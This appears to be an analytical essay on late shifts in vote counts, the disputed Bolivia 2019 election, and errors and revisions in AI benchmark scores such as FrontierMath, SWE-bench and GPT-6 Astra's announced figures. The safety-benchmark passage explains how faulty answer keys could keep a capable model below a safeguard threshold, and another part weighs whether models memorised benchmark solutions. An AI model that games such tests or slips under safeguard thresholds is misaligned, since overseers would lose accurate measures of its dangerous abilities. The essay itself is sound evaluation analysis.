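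A "red mirage" is an early Republican lead that disappears as counting continues. The data firm Hawkfish brought the term into use in August 2020. *The 'blue shift' and 'red mirage' in election results, explained* (Allen, 2026) defines both terms as a rise in the Democratic share of the vote as officials count more ballots. Neither term describes a red shift in Florida or Texas. Even in California, late mail ballots sometimes help Republicans in close races, according to Axios' *California's "red mirage" feeds MAGA fraud frenzy* (2026).

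### Ballots that arrive after Election Day

State deadlines for mail ballots also affect the pace of the count. Curiel and colleagues compared states in 2020, controlling for the volume of mail ballots and for bans on processing them early. Each additional day that a state allowed for ballots to arrive was associated with about 1.3 percentage points less of the vote being reported after 24 hours. The delay was already visible eight hours after the polls closed, even though no ballots could yet have arrived in the following days' mail. The researchers' best explanation is that longer deadlines made officials feel free to count more slowly.

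Mississippi's deadline for receiving mailed ballots is five business days after the election. The Republican National Committee challenged it, arguing that the federal laws setting a day for the election require officials to have received the ballots by then, and a federal appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Watson v. Republican National Committee* in June 2026. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that an election is the voters' choice of a candidate, which is complete when voting ends. Federal law therefore sets when people must vote but leaves states to decide when ballots must arrive. Roughly 30 states count at least some ballots that voters mail by Election Day and officials receive afterwards.

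A ruling for the Republicans would probably have reduced the blue shift only a little. Curiel and colleagues note that few ballots arrived after Election Day in 2020, even in states that accepted them. Officials already have most late-counted ballots when the polls close, such as those Orange County voters dropped off at polling places in 2018. The decision leaves states free to change their deadlines, however, so a shift measured under one set of rules may not recur at the next election.

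### The 2026 midterms

On the day before the November 2026 election, *Why California’s early returns favoring the GOP can be a ‘red mirage’* (Sabalow, 2026) warned readers not to trust an election-night lead for the state's Republicans. But Democrats led the early counts in the most closely watched House races, according to *Democrats leading in closely watched California congressional races* (Miller, 2026). They were running in districts that the state had redrawn in their favour. Late votes that favour the leading party only widen its lead, so a shift as large as the one in 2018 might have attracted little notice.

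Nationally, Democrats won control of the House and took more than 40 Republican-held seats (CBS News, *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats*, 2026). Showing a blue shift requires early and final vote totals for the same races. Growth in the number of seats won is not evidence of one, because that number rises as news organisations call more races. No national comparison of early and final totals for 2026 appears to have been published yet. California's Secretary of State is due to certify the statewide results on 11 December.

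### How often the leader changes

Most early leaders win. Curiel and colleagues found that four hours after the polls closed in the 2020 presidential election, the candidate ahead in the count was the eventual winner in 45 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. After eight hours, the number was 48. After 24 hours, the eventual loser still led only in Georgia and Pennsylvania.

Reversals were also uncommon in the 2018 House elections, even though the late votes favored Democrats. Li and colleagues compared the results posted at 10:04 a.m. Eastern time on the day after the election with the final results, excluding 42 seats without candidates from both major parties. Of the remaining 393 races, 156 moved towards the Democrat, 63 of them by 2 points or more, and 34 moved towards the Republican. In six races (1.5 percent), a Democrat who was behind that morning won.

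Five of those six wins were among the 30 races that the *New York Times* had rated as toss-ups. The risk that a late Democratic gain would overturn the morning's result was about one in 65 across all House races and one in six in the toss-ups.

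## Whether a late shift shows manipulation: Bolivia 2019 and other disputes

Losing candidates often argue that someone must have tampered with the late votes because they differ from the early ones. Young Kim argued this in 2018, as did Donald Trump in 2020. International election observers reasoned in much the same way about Bolivia's 2019 election, and their statements helped drive the president from office.

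Idrobo and colleagues treat the claim that a late shift shows fraud as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis is that there was no fraud. The accuser chooses a test statistic, a number calculated from the count, and rejects the null hypothesis if an honest count would be very unlikely to produce that number. Trump's implicit statistic was his final margin minus his early margin, and he took a negative value as proof of fraud. In Ecuador in 2017, the losing side instead compared the final margin with the margin that early trends suggested.

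Such a claim has to pass two checks. The statistic must be valid, meaning that an honest count would rarely produce the observed value, and the analyst must have calculated it correctly. Trump's statistic fails the first check because honest counts often shrink an early lead. A lawsuit over Pennsylvania's 2020 count failed it more badly. The lawsuit put the odds of the vote trend without fraud at one in a quadrillion by assuming that Joe Biden should have won as many votes in the late part of the count as in the early part, although less than a tenth of the votes were late. In Bolivia, the observers failed each check at least once.

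### A count that stopped for a day

Evo Morales was seeking a fourth term as Bolivia's president on 20 October 2019. To avoid a runoff, he needed either a majority or at least 40 percent of the vote with a 10-point lead over the runner-up, Carlos Mesa. At 7:50 p.m. the electoral authority announced that Morales led by 7.87 points, with about 84 percent of voting booths counted. It then published no new results for almost a day. When it resumed, his lead was 10.15 points, and in the final count it was 10.57.

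That evening the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body that had sent 92 experts and observers, issued a statement expressing surprise at a "drastic and hard-to-explain change" in the trend (reproduced in MercoPress, 2019). The OAS then audited the election at the government's request, and on 10 November its preliminary findings listed the late shift among several concerns. Morales agreed to a new election that afternoon. Within hours the heads of the military and police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico. Also on 10 November, the European Union backed a new vote in *Statement by High Representative/Vice-President Federica Mogherini on the developments in Bolivia* (Mogherini, 2019).

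Bolivia's legislature annulled the election on 23 November, according to the OAS's *General Elections 2019 and 2020, Plurinational State of Bolivia, Final Report*. By then security forces under an interim government had killed 20 of Morales's supporters in two incidents. Luis Arce, Morales's former economy minister, won the new election in October 2020 with 55.1 percent of the vote.

The shift that caused alarm in Bolivia was 2.7 points, less than half the shift in California's 39th district. The late booths held 16 percent of the valid votes, so Morales had to win them by about 21 points to reach the threshold. He won them by about 25 points, as calculated from the completion identity.

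A margin of that size had a precedent in the 2016 referendum on whether Morales could run again. His side trailed by 7.6 points with 83 percent of the results verified but lost by only 2.6, a shift of 5 points (Rosnick and Wu, 2022, *Nickels Before Dimes*). The OAS observed that referendum too and raised no concern about the late votes.

### Why later tally sheets favoured Morales

Bolivia chooses its poll workers by lot from the voters registered at each booth. These workers count the paper ballots by hand and fill in a tally sheet. An operator photographs the sheet, types the totals into a phone app and sends both. Staff at a central office then retype the totals from the photograph, and if the two sets of totals match, the sheet enters the preliminary count.

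Idrobo and colleagues argue that booths with less-educated voters, who favoured Morales, finish slightly later because their poll workers are also less educated and take longer to complete the paperwork. Even a short delay could change a booth's place in the reporting order considerably, because 97 percent of booths transmitted their results between 4:30 and 9 p.m. At the busiest time, a ten-minute delay moved a booth from the 36th percentile to the 46th.

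To test this explanation, Idrobo and colleagues measured how fast Morales's margin rose with transmission time, then added data on each booth's location and voters to the analysis.

| Factors taken into account | Rise in Morales's margin per 45 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 points |
| Whether the booth is in the lowlands, where Morales is weaker | 4.3 points |
| Also education and rurality | 3.7 points |
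| Also the precinct's vote in 2016 | 1.9 points |
| Also the department, and how its 2016 vote relates to its 2019 vote | 0.8 points |

About nine-tenths of the trend disappears. Most of these factors describe whole municipalities or precincts, so differences between neighbouring booths could explain some of the rest, but the table cannot show whether they do.

### A real jump and two false ones

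Central staff picked tally sheets to verify at random from those waiting, rather than in order of arrival. This made little difference while they kept up with the phone app, but at 8:07 p.m. verification stopped until the next morning, while transmission continued.

Suppose 100 sheets arrive and the incumbent's share rises by half a point with each, from 10 percent on the first to 59.5 percent on the last. If staff verify the first 50 in order, his share on the fiftieth is 34.5 percent. If they then wait for the rest to arrive and verify those in random order, his share on the next sheet is 47 percent on average. That is a jump of more than 12 points without any fraud.

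In its preliminary audit, the OAS found a jump of this kind at the pause, when staff had verified 95.6 percent of the sheets that would enter the preliminary count. The jump was real, but it was predictable from the order in which staff verified the sheets. In its final audit, in December, the OAS instead examined a cutoff of 95 percent, which it called arbitrary, and reported "a massive and unexplainable surge" in the last 5 percent. Idrobo and colleagues found no jump at that cutoff.

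The apparent surge came from how the OAS drew its trend line, averaging the results of nearby booths separately on each side of the cutoff. Averages just before the cutoff used only earlier booths, where Morales was weaker, and were too low, while those just after it used only later booths and were too high. This made a steady rise look like a jump. A method that allows for the slope put the jump at 2.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4.4 to 7.3. The OAS chart also left out the 4.4 percent of sheets that never entered the preliminary count, although the OAS reported that its analysis included them.

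The OAS also checked Bolivia's slower, official count and again saw a sharp rise in the last 5 percent. But it had sorted the times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came right after 7:01 a.m. The rise disappears when the times are sorted correctly. David Rosnick of the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank, found the mistake after the underlying files became public.

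### The case for fraud

Irfan Nooruddin of Georgetown University, the analyst commissioned by the OAS, defended his findings in Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia’s 2019 election was problematic. Here’s why* (2020). He accepted that late booths might come from Morales's strongholds, but questioned whether that could explain the size of the change. In the last 5 percent of the count, Morales gained 167,000 votes and Mesa 50,000. Six of Bolivia's nine departments still had booths to report, and in all six Morales did better in the late booths than in the earlier ones. In Chuquisaca, Mesa led by an average of 12 points in the earlier booths, but Morales led by 44 in the late ones.

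The departmental figures rule out one innocent explanation, that pro-Morales departments reported last, but rural or less-educated booths within each department could still have reported more slowly, which would produce the same pattern. Nooruddin's stronger argument, that gradual differences between booths could not cause a sudden break at 95 percent, fails because the break was an artefact.

Escobari and Hoover (2020), in *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, treated the halt in publication as a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides cases into groups much as a researcher would. Booths published before the halt were the control group, and the 5,580 published later were the ones that someone could have altered. Morales's margin was 16.3 points higher in the later group. Because these booths might always have favoured him, Escobari and Hoover matched booths to their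 votes in the 2016 referendum. The difference between the groups in that vote was 13.3 points, and they attributed the remaining 3.0 points to fraud.

Rosnick and Wu used the same referendum to argue that the shift was ordinary. They compared the booths that were late in 2016 with those that were late in 2019, which were not necessarily the same ones. Escobari and Hoover compared the booths that were late in 2019 with those same booths in 2016, which better removes lasting differences between places.

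The 3.0 points apply only to the late booths, so they amount to about 0.5 points of the national margin. Morales cleared the threshold by 0.57 points, or some 35,000 votes, so subtracting this estimate alone would have left him just above it. Escobari and Hoover reached a larger figure, 2.5 percent of valid votes, by also using the results of smaller parties and looking for fraud in the earlier booths. The earlier booths, which the natural experiment had used as its control group, accounted for 1.9 of the 2.5 points of alleged fraud.

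Escobari and Hoover's *Late-Arriving Votes and Electoral Fraud* (2024) estimates that Morales's lead would have been 2.88 points smaller if his margin had risen during the count only as fast as it did in the same booths' 2016 votes. It also reports a 10.9-point jump after 95 percent of tally sheets had been transmitted. They suggest that altering tally sheets takes time, so fraudulent ones would arrive late.

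The main dispute is over what the 2016 votes can control for. Comparing each booth's 2019 result with its 2016 result removes anything that affected both votes equally, such as a lasting rural preference for Morales, but not changes in opinion between the two votes. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024) reply in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* that if rural and urban voters had grown further apart since 2016, Morales's margin would have risen faster during an honest count. They also show that the 2019 results were already converging on the 2016 ones before the halt. The jump at 95 percent also appears in the 2016 votes, although neither side considers that referendum fraudulent.

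Rosnick and Wu tested the method by applying Escobari and Hoover's 2020 models to simulated elections without fraud, and the models reliably indicated fraud. This is serious evidence against the method, though its strength depends on how closely the simulations resemble Bolivia. Rosnick and Wu's paper came from CEPR, which had called for a retraction within a day of the OAS statement, and the listing for the 2022 paper by Idrobo and colleagues also shows a CEPR affiliation for Rodríguez. Anyone can verify the sorting error and the 2016 jump, regardless of the critics' sympathies.

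### Fraud that a trend cannot rule out

Idrobo and colleagues claim only that the pattern of the count can be explained without fraud, not that the election was clean. Morales won by so little that tampering too small to show up in the trend could have changed the result.

The audit also relied on evidence unrelated to the trend. It reported altered tally sheets, forged signatures and manipulation of the results system, and concluded that "a series of willful actions were taken to alter the results". Rosnick and Wu dispute the handwriting evidence. They note that poorly trained poll workers kept turning to election notaries for help, so one person's writing on several sheets need not mean forgery. Accounts of the halt also conflict. According to Escobari and Hoover, the firm running the system said that the electoral authority had ordered the halt for no technical reason, while Idrobo and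 colleagues report that Bolivian prosecutors later traced it to technical errors. Such questions can be settled with documents and witnesses but not with vote shares.

### Mexico and Honduras

Andrés Manuel López Obrador lost Mexico's 2006 presidential election by less than 0.6 percentage points and complained that the lead had changed too seldom as results came in. His rival moved ahead after only 26 booths had reported and stayed there, which López Obrador's allies thought implausible in such a close race. They accused the government of arranging the results to give his rival an early boost. Idrobo and colleagues cite simulations by political scientists Leonardo Antenangeli and Francisco Cantú that produced few lead changes even in a race this close. Antenangeli and Cantú also used facts such as each booth's distance from the district office to predict when it should have reported. Removing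 or reordering the booths that reported at unexpected times made little difference to the trend.

In Honduras in 2017, the challenger led by 5 points with 57 percent of the vote counted, but the incumbent won by 1.3 points, so the late votes must have favoured the incumbent by about 10 points. Nooruddin, who also analysed this election for the OAS, accepted that the challenger's strongholds might have reported first, but found it suspicious that the challenger's lead collapsed in the same way in every department. The 18 departmental graphs were identical in shape and scale, which could not happen with real results. Idrobo and colleagues believe that every graph showed the national trend, with only the times on the horizontal axis changed.

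*The Economist* also found the Honduran count worrying, because the late swing was the same size in rural and urban municipalities. But the innocent explanation was that towns report before villages in the same municipality. If so, the swing should be largest in municipalities that mix towns and villages and smallest in those that are almost all one or the other, a comparison *The Economist* did not make.

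### Looking for a residue

A better test is to predict the direction and approximate size of the shift from the order in which officials processed the votes and from how similar places voted before. Subtracting this prediction from the actual shift leaves the residue. Analysts should choose any cutoff before looking at the results, and it should match an event in the count, such as a halt in verification.

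A residue is whatever the model doesn't explain, and calling it fraud assumes that the model includes every innocent cause. Rosnick and Wu note that the possible causes are almost endless, and could even include a candidate mispronouncing a popular mayor's name. The residue is stronger evidence of fraud if it is larger than the model's usual errors and appears where a specific account of the tampering predicts. Investigators would then know which tally sheets to compare with the paper ballots.

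The same test applies when a laboratory revises a published score, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A reader can calculate how far the stated cause, such as a corrected answer key, would move the score and compare that with the actual revision. Any difference is a reason to ask for the results on each test item, but does not by itself show that the laboratory manipulated the score.

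## Evidence from re-marking AI benchmarks

Readers can make this calculation for FrontierMath, because Epoch AI has published how many problems it corrected and at least one model has scores on both versions of the test.

Epoch AI's first estimate of the error rate was misleading. When it released the benchmark, it estimated that 7 percent of the problems had a fatal ambiguity in the question or a mistake in the answer key or checking code (Epoch AI, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 2025). The AI-assisted review it announced in May 2026 raised the figure to about a third, and by the second version in June it was 42 percent. The breakdown below is based on the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

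| Problems | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| In the original version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| In version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

The final figure is six times the first estimate. Counts of known errors tend to start low because they include only the errors people have found so far. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems, and assumed a rate of 10 percent to be cautious.

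### Unsolvable problems that looked hard

Epoch AI made that assumption when it estimated how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve. It made 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 problems from Tiers 1–3. A single run solved 29 percent of the problems and the 32 runs together solved 46 percent, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Another 95 runs, most by other models, raised the total to 165 problems, or 57 percent. Epoch AI guessed that further runs would never raise it past 70 percent. It set aside 10 percent of the problems as faulty and concluded that about 20 percent were probably too hard.

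The later audit suggests another explanation. If 43 percent of the problems were faulty and no answer to them could earn a mark, then no number of runs could have solved more than 57 percent, which is what the models had already solved. The exact match shouldn't be taken literally, because models can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty problem. But there were enough faulty problems to account for all those that Epoch AI thought were out of reach.

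Running a model again cannot reveal a wrong answer key, because the model can give the right answer every time and get no credit for it. Epoch AI picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. A very hard problem and a wrong answer key would both produce that result, so someone has to check the key to tell which is the cause.

### Why correction raises strong models most

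Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's problems is faulty, and that a model would solve a share a of all the problems if the marking were perfect. Suppose also that the faulty problems are as hard as the others and that the model never gets credit for them. Then

published score = a(1 − e)

Correcting the faulty problems raises the score by ae. With e at 0.3, a strong model and a weak one fare very differently.

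| True accuracy | Published score | Rise after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 27 points |
| 20% | 14% | 6 points |

Re-marking raises a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the strong model had more right answers marked wrong. The two models stay in the same order, but the gap between them grows from 49 points to 70. On the faulty version, even a perfect model would score 70 percent. As models near that limit, their scores bunch together, and progress seems to slow even if the models are improving as fast as before.

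Scores on the original FrontierMath had begun to bunch in this way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists Tiers 1–3 scores of 47.6 percent for GPT-5.4, 50.0 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 51.7 for GPT-5.5 and 52.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro. All four are within five points of one another and not far below 57 percent.

The assumption that models get no credit for faulty problems is reasonable for FrontierMath, because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, and a model will hardly ever match a wrong one by luck. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses will match a wrong key a quarter of the time. If b is the chance that a model gets credit for a faulty question, correction changes its score by e(a − b). For a model that only guesses, a and b are both 0.25, so its score doesn't change. A model that has memorised the faulty key has a high b, so its score could fall.

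### GPT-5.4 Pro before and after

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the original problems. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark results, lists the same model's scores on version 2. Both sets of scores cover only the private problems, not the twelve that Epoch AI has made public.

| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | Version 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
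| Tiers 1–3 | 50% of 290 | 82% of 285 | 32 points |
| Tier 4 | 38% of 48 | 59% of 41 | 21 points |

If the version 2 scores are the model's true accuracy, the formula predicts original scores of 0.82 × 0.57, or 47 percent, on Tiers 1–3, and 0.59 × 0.62, or 37 percent, on Tier 4. The actual original scores were 50 and 38 percent. The stated cause is therefore large enough to explain the whole rise. It predicts a slightly larger rise than the actual one, perhaps because the model earned credit on a few of the faulty problems.

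Most of the rise came from correcting problems rather than removing them. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had failed every removed problem, dropping them would have added only about 1 point on Tiers 1–3 and 6 points on Tier 4.

It is unclear from Epoch AI's announcement whether it re-marked stored answers or ran the models again, so some of the change could come from new runs. New runs can have different limits. In 2025, GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 25 to 29 percent when Epoch AI let it process ten times as much text. That gain of 4 points is small compared with a rise of 32 points.

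The comparison also helps test the suspicion that OpenAI's models memorised solutions to FrontierMath problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, so its models could in principle have learned them. A model that had memorised the solutions would have repeated their mistakes and earned credit on the faulty problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have earned very little credit on those. It did solve 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others, but Epoch AI found the difference was not statistically significant.

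### Rankings on the corrected version

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were "higher across the board" on version 2 and that the ranking of models was similar. The formula predicts this when all models face the same faulty problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4.

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent on the corrected Tier 4. On the original version, it solved only 51.7 percent of the easier problems in Tiers 1–3. Anyone who compared the two figures without knowing about the correction would have credited the model with a large improvement that came mostly from the change in marking.

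Epoch AI also released the corrected scores in stages. According to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch first posted results for some models, including recent versions of Claude Opus, and said Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Pro models would follow shortly. The first ranking for version 2 therefore lacked some of the strongest models.

Rankings can also mix old scores with new ones. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* page, which collects results from several sources, lists GPT-5.5 Pro's April 2026 score on the original problems alongside version 2 scores. GPT-5.5 Pro appears just below Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 46.3 percent on version 2. The older GPT-5.4 Pro scored 59 percent on version 2, so GPT-5.5 Pro probably ranks below Qwen3.8-Max because of the change of version and not the models' ability.

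### Tests that are too lenient

Correction lowers scores when the original marking accepted wrong answers. This is common in coding benchmarks, which usually mark a program by running it on a set of test inputs. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't include.

If a share h of a model's wrong programs passes the tests, then

published score = a + h(1 − a)

If the tests accept 30 percent of wrong answers (h = 0.3), a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent scores 93 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 20 percent scores 44 percent. Better tests would lower the strong model's score by up to 3 points and the weak model's by up to 24. This is the reverse of the effect of wrong answer keys, because a weak model gives more wrong answers that the tests can accept.

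*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2023) documented lenient marking in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. After the researchers generated about 80 times as many tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent and ChatGPT's from 73.2 to 63.4. The original tests had therefore accepted about half of GPT-4's wrong programs but only about a quarter of ChatGPT's. This means h differs between models, and the simple formula gets the relative size of these two falls wrong. Perhaps a stronger model's mistakes are subtler and need more tests to expose.

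When h differs between models, the ranking can change. Phind-CodeLlama, a model that anyone could download, was slightly behind ChatGPT on the original tests, but re-marking lowered its score by only about 4 points, which put it ahead.

FrontierMath can be lenient in another way, because it marks only the final answer. GPT-5.2 Pro solved two Tier 4 problems using numerical shortcuts their author had not intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another after apparently finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. These answers were correct, so fixing the answer key would not change their marks, but they are weaker evidence of the ability the problems were meant to test.

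### Rechecking only the failures

An audit can find only the kinds of error it checks for. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 tasks and gets credit for 60. Of those 60 answers, 6 are actually wrong, and of the other 40, 4 are actually right, so the true score is 58. If the developer reviews only the 40 failures, it will find the 4 missing marks and raise the score to 64. Each correction is justified, but the score is now 6 points too high instead of 2.

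Developers have good reason to start with a strong model's failures, because there are few to read and the answer key may be at fault. But a review of failures alone can only raise the score. If a developer reviews only its own model this way, that model also gains an unfair advantage over its competitors.

In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix a reported fault in real software, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems, from a set of 500, that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4 percent of them had flawed tests that rejected working repairs. That percentage does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose the problems for their high failure rate. The roughly 82 flawed problems are about 16 percent of the 500, so at least that share of the whole set is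 flawed.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) instead added tests to catch bad repairs that had passed, and found 345 among the submissions to SWE-bench. The corrections affected 24.4 percent of entries in the SWE-bench Verified ranking and caused 11 changes of rank. This audit could only lower scores, because it only added tests. The same benchmark can reject good repairs on some problems and accept bad ones on others, so the two results do not conflict, and neither audit alone gives the net error.

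Before the full audit, Epoch AI's small corrections to FrontierMath all raised scores. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 gained credit for both problems, while two other settings of GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-5 Pro each gained credit for one. The tier has 48 problems, so each credit was worth about 2 percentage points. Epoch AI applied the fix to every model, which kept the comparison fair. It is unclear how Epoch AI came to examine those two problems, so the increases may reflect which problems it checked as well as the faults it found.

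Epoch AI's 2026 audit was broader, covering the benchmark's problems and not just one model's failures, so a rise in every score is better evidence that the original marking was too harsh. AI-assisted review may still miss some errors. If a reviewing model flags a problem only when its own answer differs from the key, it will miss any problem where it gives the same wrong answer as the key.

Mistakes in the human solutions matter more as models improve. If a model can solve nearly every problem on a test, many of the answers marked wrong may be right, and correcting those marks raises its score. Answers first marked right are less likely to have been mismarked, because the model and the human solver would both have had to reach the same wrong result.

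### Faulty judges and unusual questions

Some benchmarks use a language model to judge whether an answer matches the key, so the marks can be wrong even if the key is right. Ballon, Algaba, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of error in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. They created a revised benchmark, Omni-MATH-2, by going through all 4,428 competition mathematics problems in Omni-MATH, adding missing information and setting apart 247 problems that did not suit exact-answer marking.

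They then had Omni-Judge, the model built for the original benchmark, and GPT-5 mini mark the same answers. Where the two judges disagreed, human experts decided which was right, and they found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4 percent of cases. That figure covers only the disagreements, so Omni-Judge was not necessarily wrong about most answers, and any mistakes the judges shared would have gone unnoticed. But a developer who corrected every answer key and kept the old judge would still publish wrong scores.

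Reading thousands of questions is expensive, so Truong, Tu, Hardy and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University looked for a way to decide which to check first. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, they used the results of many models to flag questions that did not fit the general pattern, such as those that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the flagged questions proved faulty when experts reviewed them. Because the method does not depend on whether one particular model passed or failed, it can find errors that raise scores as well as errors that lower them. It is less likely to find a fault that affects all models in the same way.

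Correcting the benchmark changed the ranking much more in the Stanford work than on FrontierMath. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, moved from near the bottom of one ranking there to second place. Large moves like this happen most easily when models have nearly equal scores. If ten models are within 2 points of one another, a few faulty questions can decide their order, even though correcting them barely changes any score. On FrontierMath, scores changed a great deal, but the faults had lowered them all in much the same way.

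### Safety benchmarks

No safety benchmark appears to have had a published audit as thorough as FrontierMath's, which reviewed every item and compared models' scores before and after. The closest case is CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for such tests. Applying it to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percent. The original marking was too lenient, which made the agents look more dangerous than they were.

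Wrong answer keys would have the opposite effect on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 70 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If the answer keys for three tasks in ten reject every correct solution, a model that can solve 90 percent of the tasks will score 63 percent, and the developer will not have to add the safeguards. The strongest models lose the most marks under the formula, so the error would be largest for the models that most need the safeguards.

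## Evidence from first announcements and later tests of AI models

Testing a model again can produce a different score even if every answer is graded correctly. The first score for a new model usually comes from its developer, which chooses the test conditions. An independent test may use a different version of the model, computing budget, harness or set of problems, and often several of these differ at once.

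### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then its most powerful reasoning model, had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath's problems. Most rival models scored around 2 percent. In Epoch AI's test, published in April 2025, o3 scored about 10 percent. Crouse (2025) notes in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that the number of problems in FrontierMath had since changed.

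Chance cannot explain the gap. On a 290-problem test, a score of 10 percent has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the two results differ by about 15 points. The faulty problems that Epoch AI found in 2026 do not explain the gap either, since they would have lowered both scores.

The new problem set is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Even if o3 solved a quarter of the December problems and none of those added later, the set would have had to grow to two and a half times its original size for the score to fall to 10 percent.

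Computing budget and harness are more likely causes. OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, one of at most 10 percent and one of at least 25 percent, and the headlines reported the higher one. OpenAI also reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved 32 percent of the problems with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11 percent. Epoch AI's staff read the transcripts of OpenAI's run and found them extremely long, with the model often catching its own mistakes. They knew of no way for the public to get that performance from o3-mini. Raising the length limit may not have been enough by itself, however, because doing so later raised GPT-5's score only slightly.

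The effect of the model version is the hardest to isolate, because OpenAI never released the version it tested in December. Epoch AI's result therefore does not prove that OpenAI's was false. But the announced score was about 15 points too high for the released model, which was the only one customers could use.

### The revisions to GPT-6 Astra's scores

OpenAI changed its 3 September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra several times in little more than a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement page. OpenAI first published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it for reasons it would not disclose, and republished it that afternoon with different figures. The company said the withdrawal was unrelated to the benchmark scores.

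The last column below comes from a later version of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are Claude models from Anthropic. The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes things up, so lower is better.

| Figure | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
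| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (recent flaws) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 98.6% (press draft) | 99.99% | 99.9% |

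Five of the nine figures returned to their original values. The four lasting changes were small. Two raised Astra's scores, by 1.3 and 0.2 points, and two raised the scores of Anthropic's models, by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

The figures readers saw on the first evening were more favorable to Astra than the later ones. Its lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest problems was nearly 20 points instead of 10, and its hallucination rate was about a fifth of Sol's instead of a third. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the changes as mostly in one direction, which fits these temporary figures better than the ones that lasted.

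OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. Readers can check this for FrontierMath by converting each Tier 4 score to a number of problems solved out of the 41 private ones. Fable 5.1 went from 36 problems solved to 32, then to 34 and back to 36. The drop from 36 to 32 is about 10 percentage points, which is more than OpenAI described, but a second run could plausibly produce a difference of only four problems.

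Readers cannot check the hallucination rate this way. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Forlini that Astra's system card does not give the number of test items. With 250 items, the drop from 4.2 to 2 percent would come from five or six answers, but with 5,000 it would come from 110, which is far too many for chance. Both models' rates later returned to exactly their first values, which suggests that OpenAI restored its original results rather than running the test a third time.

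OpenAI has given two explanations for Sol's ExploitBench scores of 11.5 and 5.5 percent. The test asks a model to attack 20 recently discovered flaws in the Chrome browser. OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5 percent came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. In a footnote to the later version of the announcement, OpenAI instead attributes the 5.5 percent to a limit of 300 turns, which it says customers would not face. Each score may be accurate for its settings, but the explanations conflict on which settings are closer to the product on sale.

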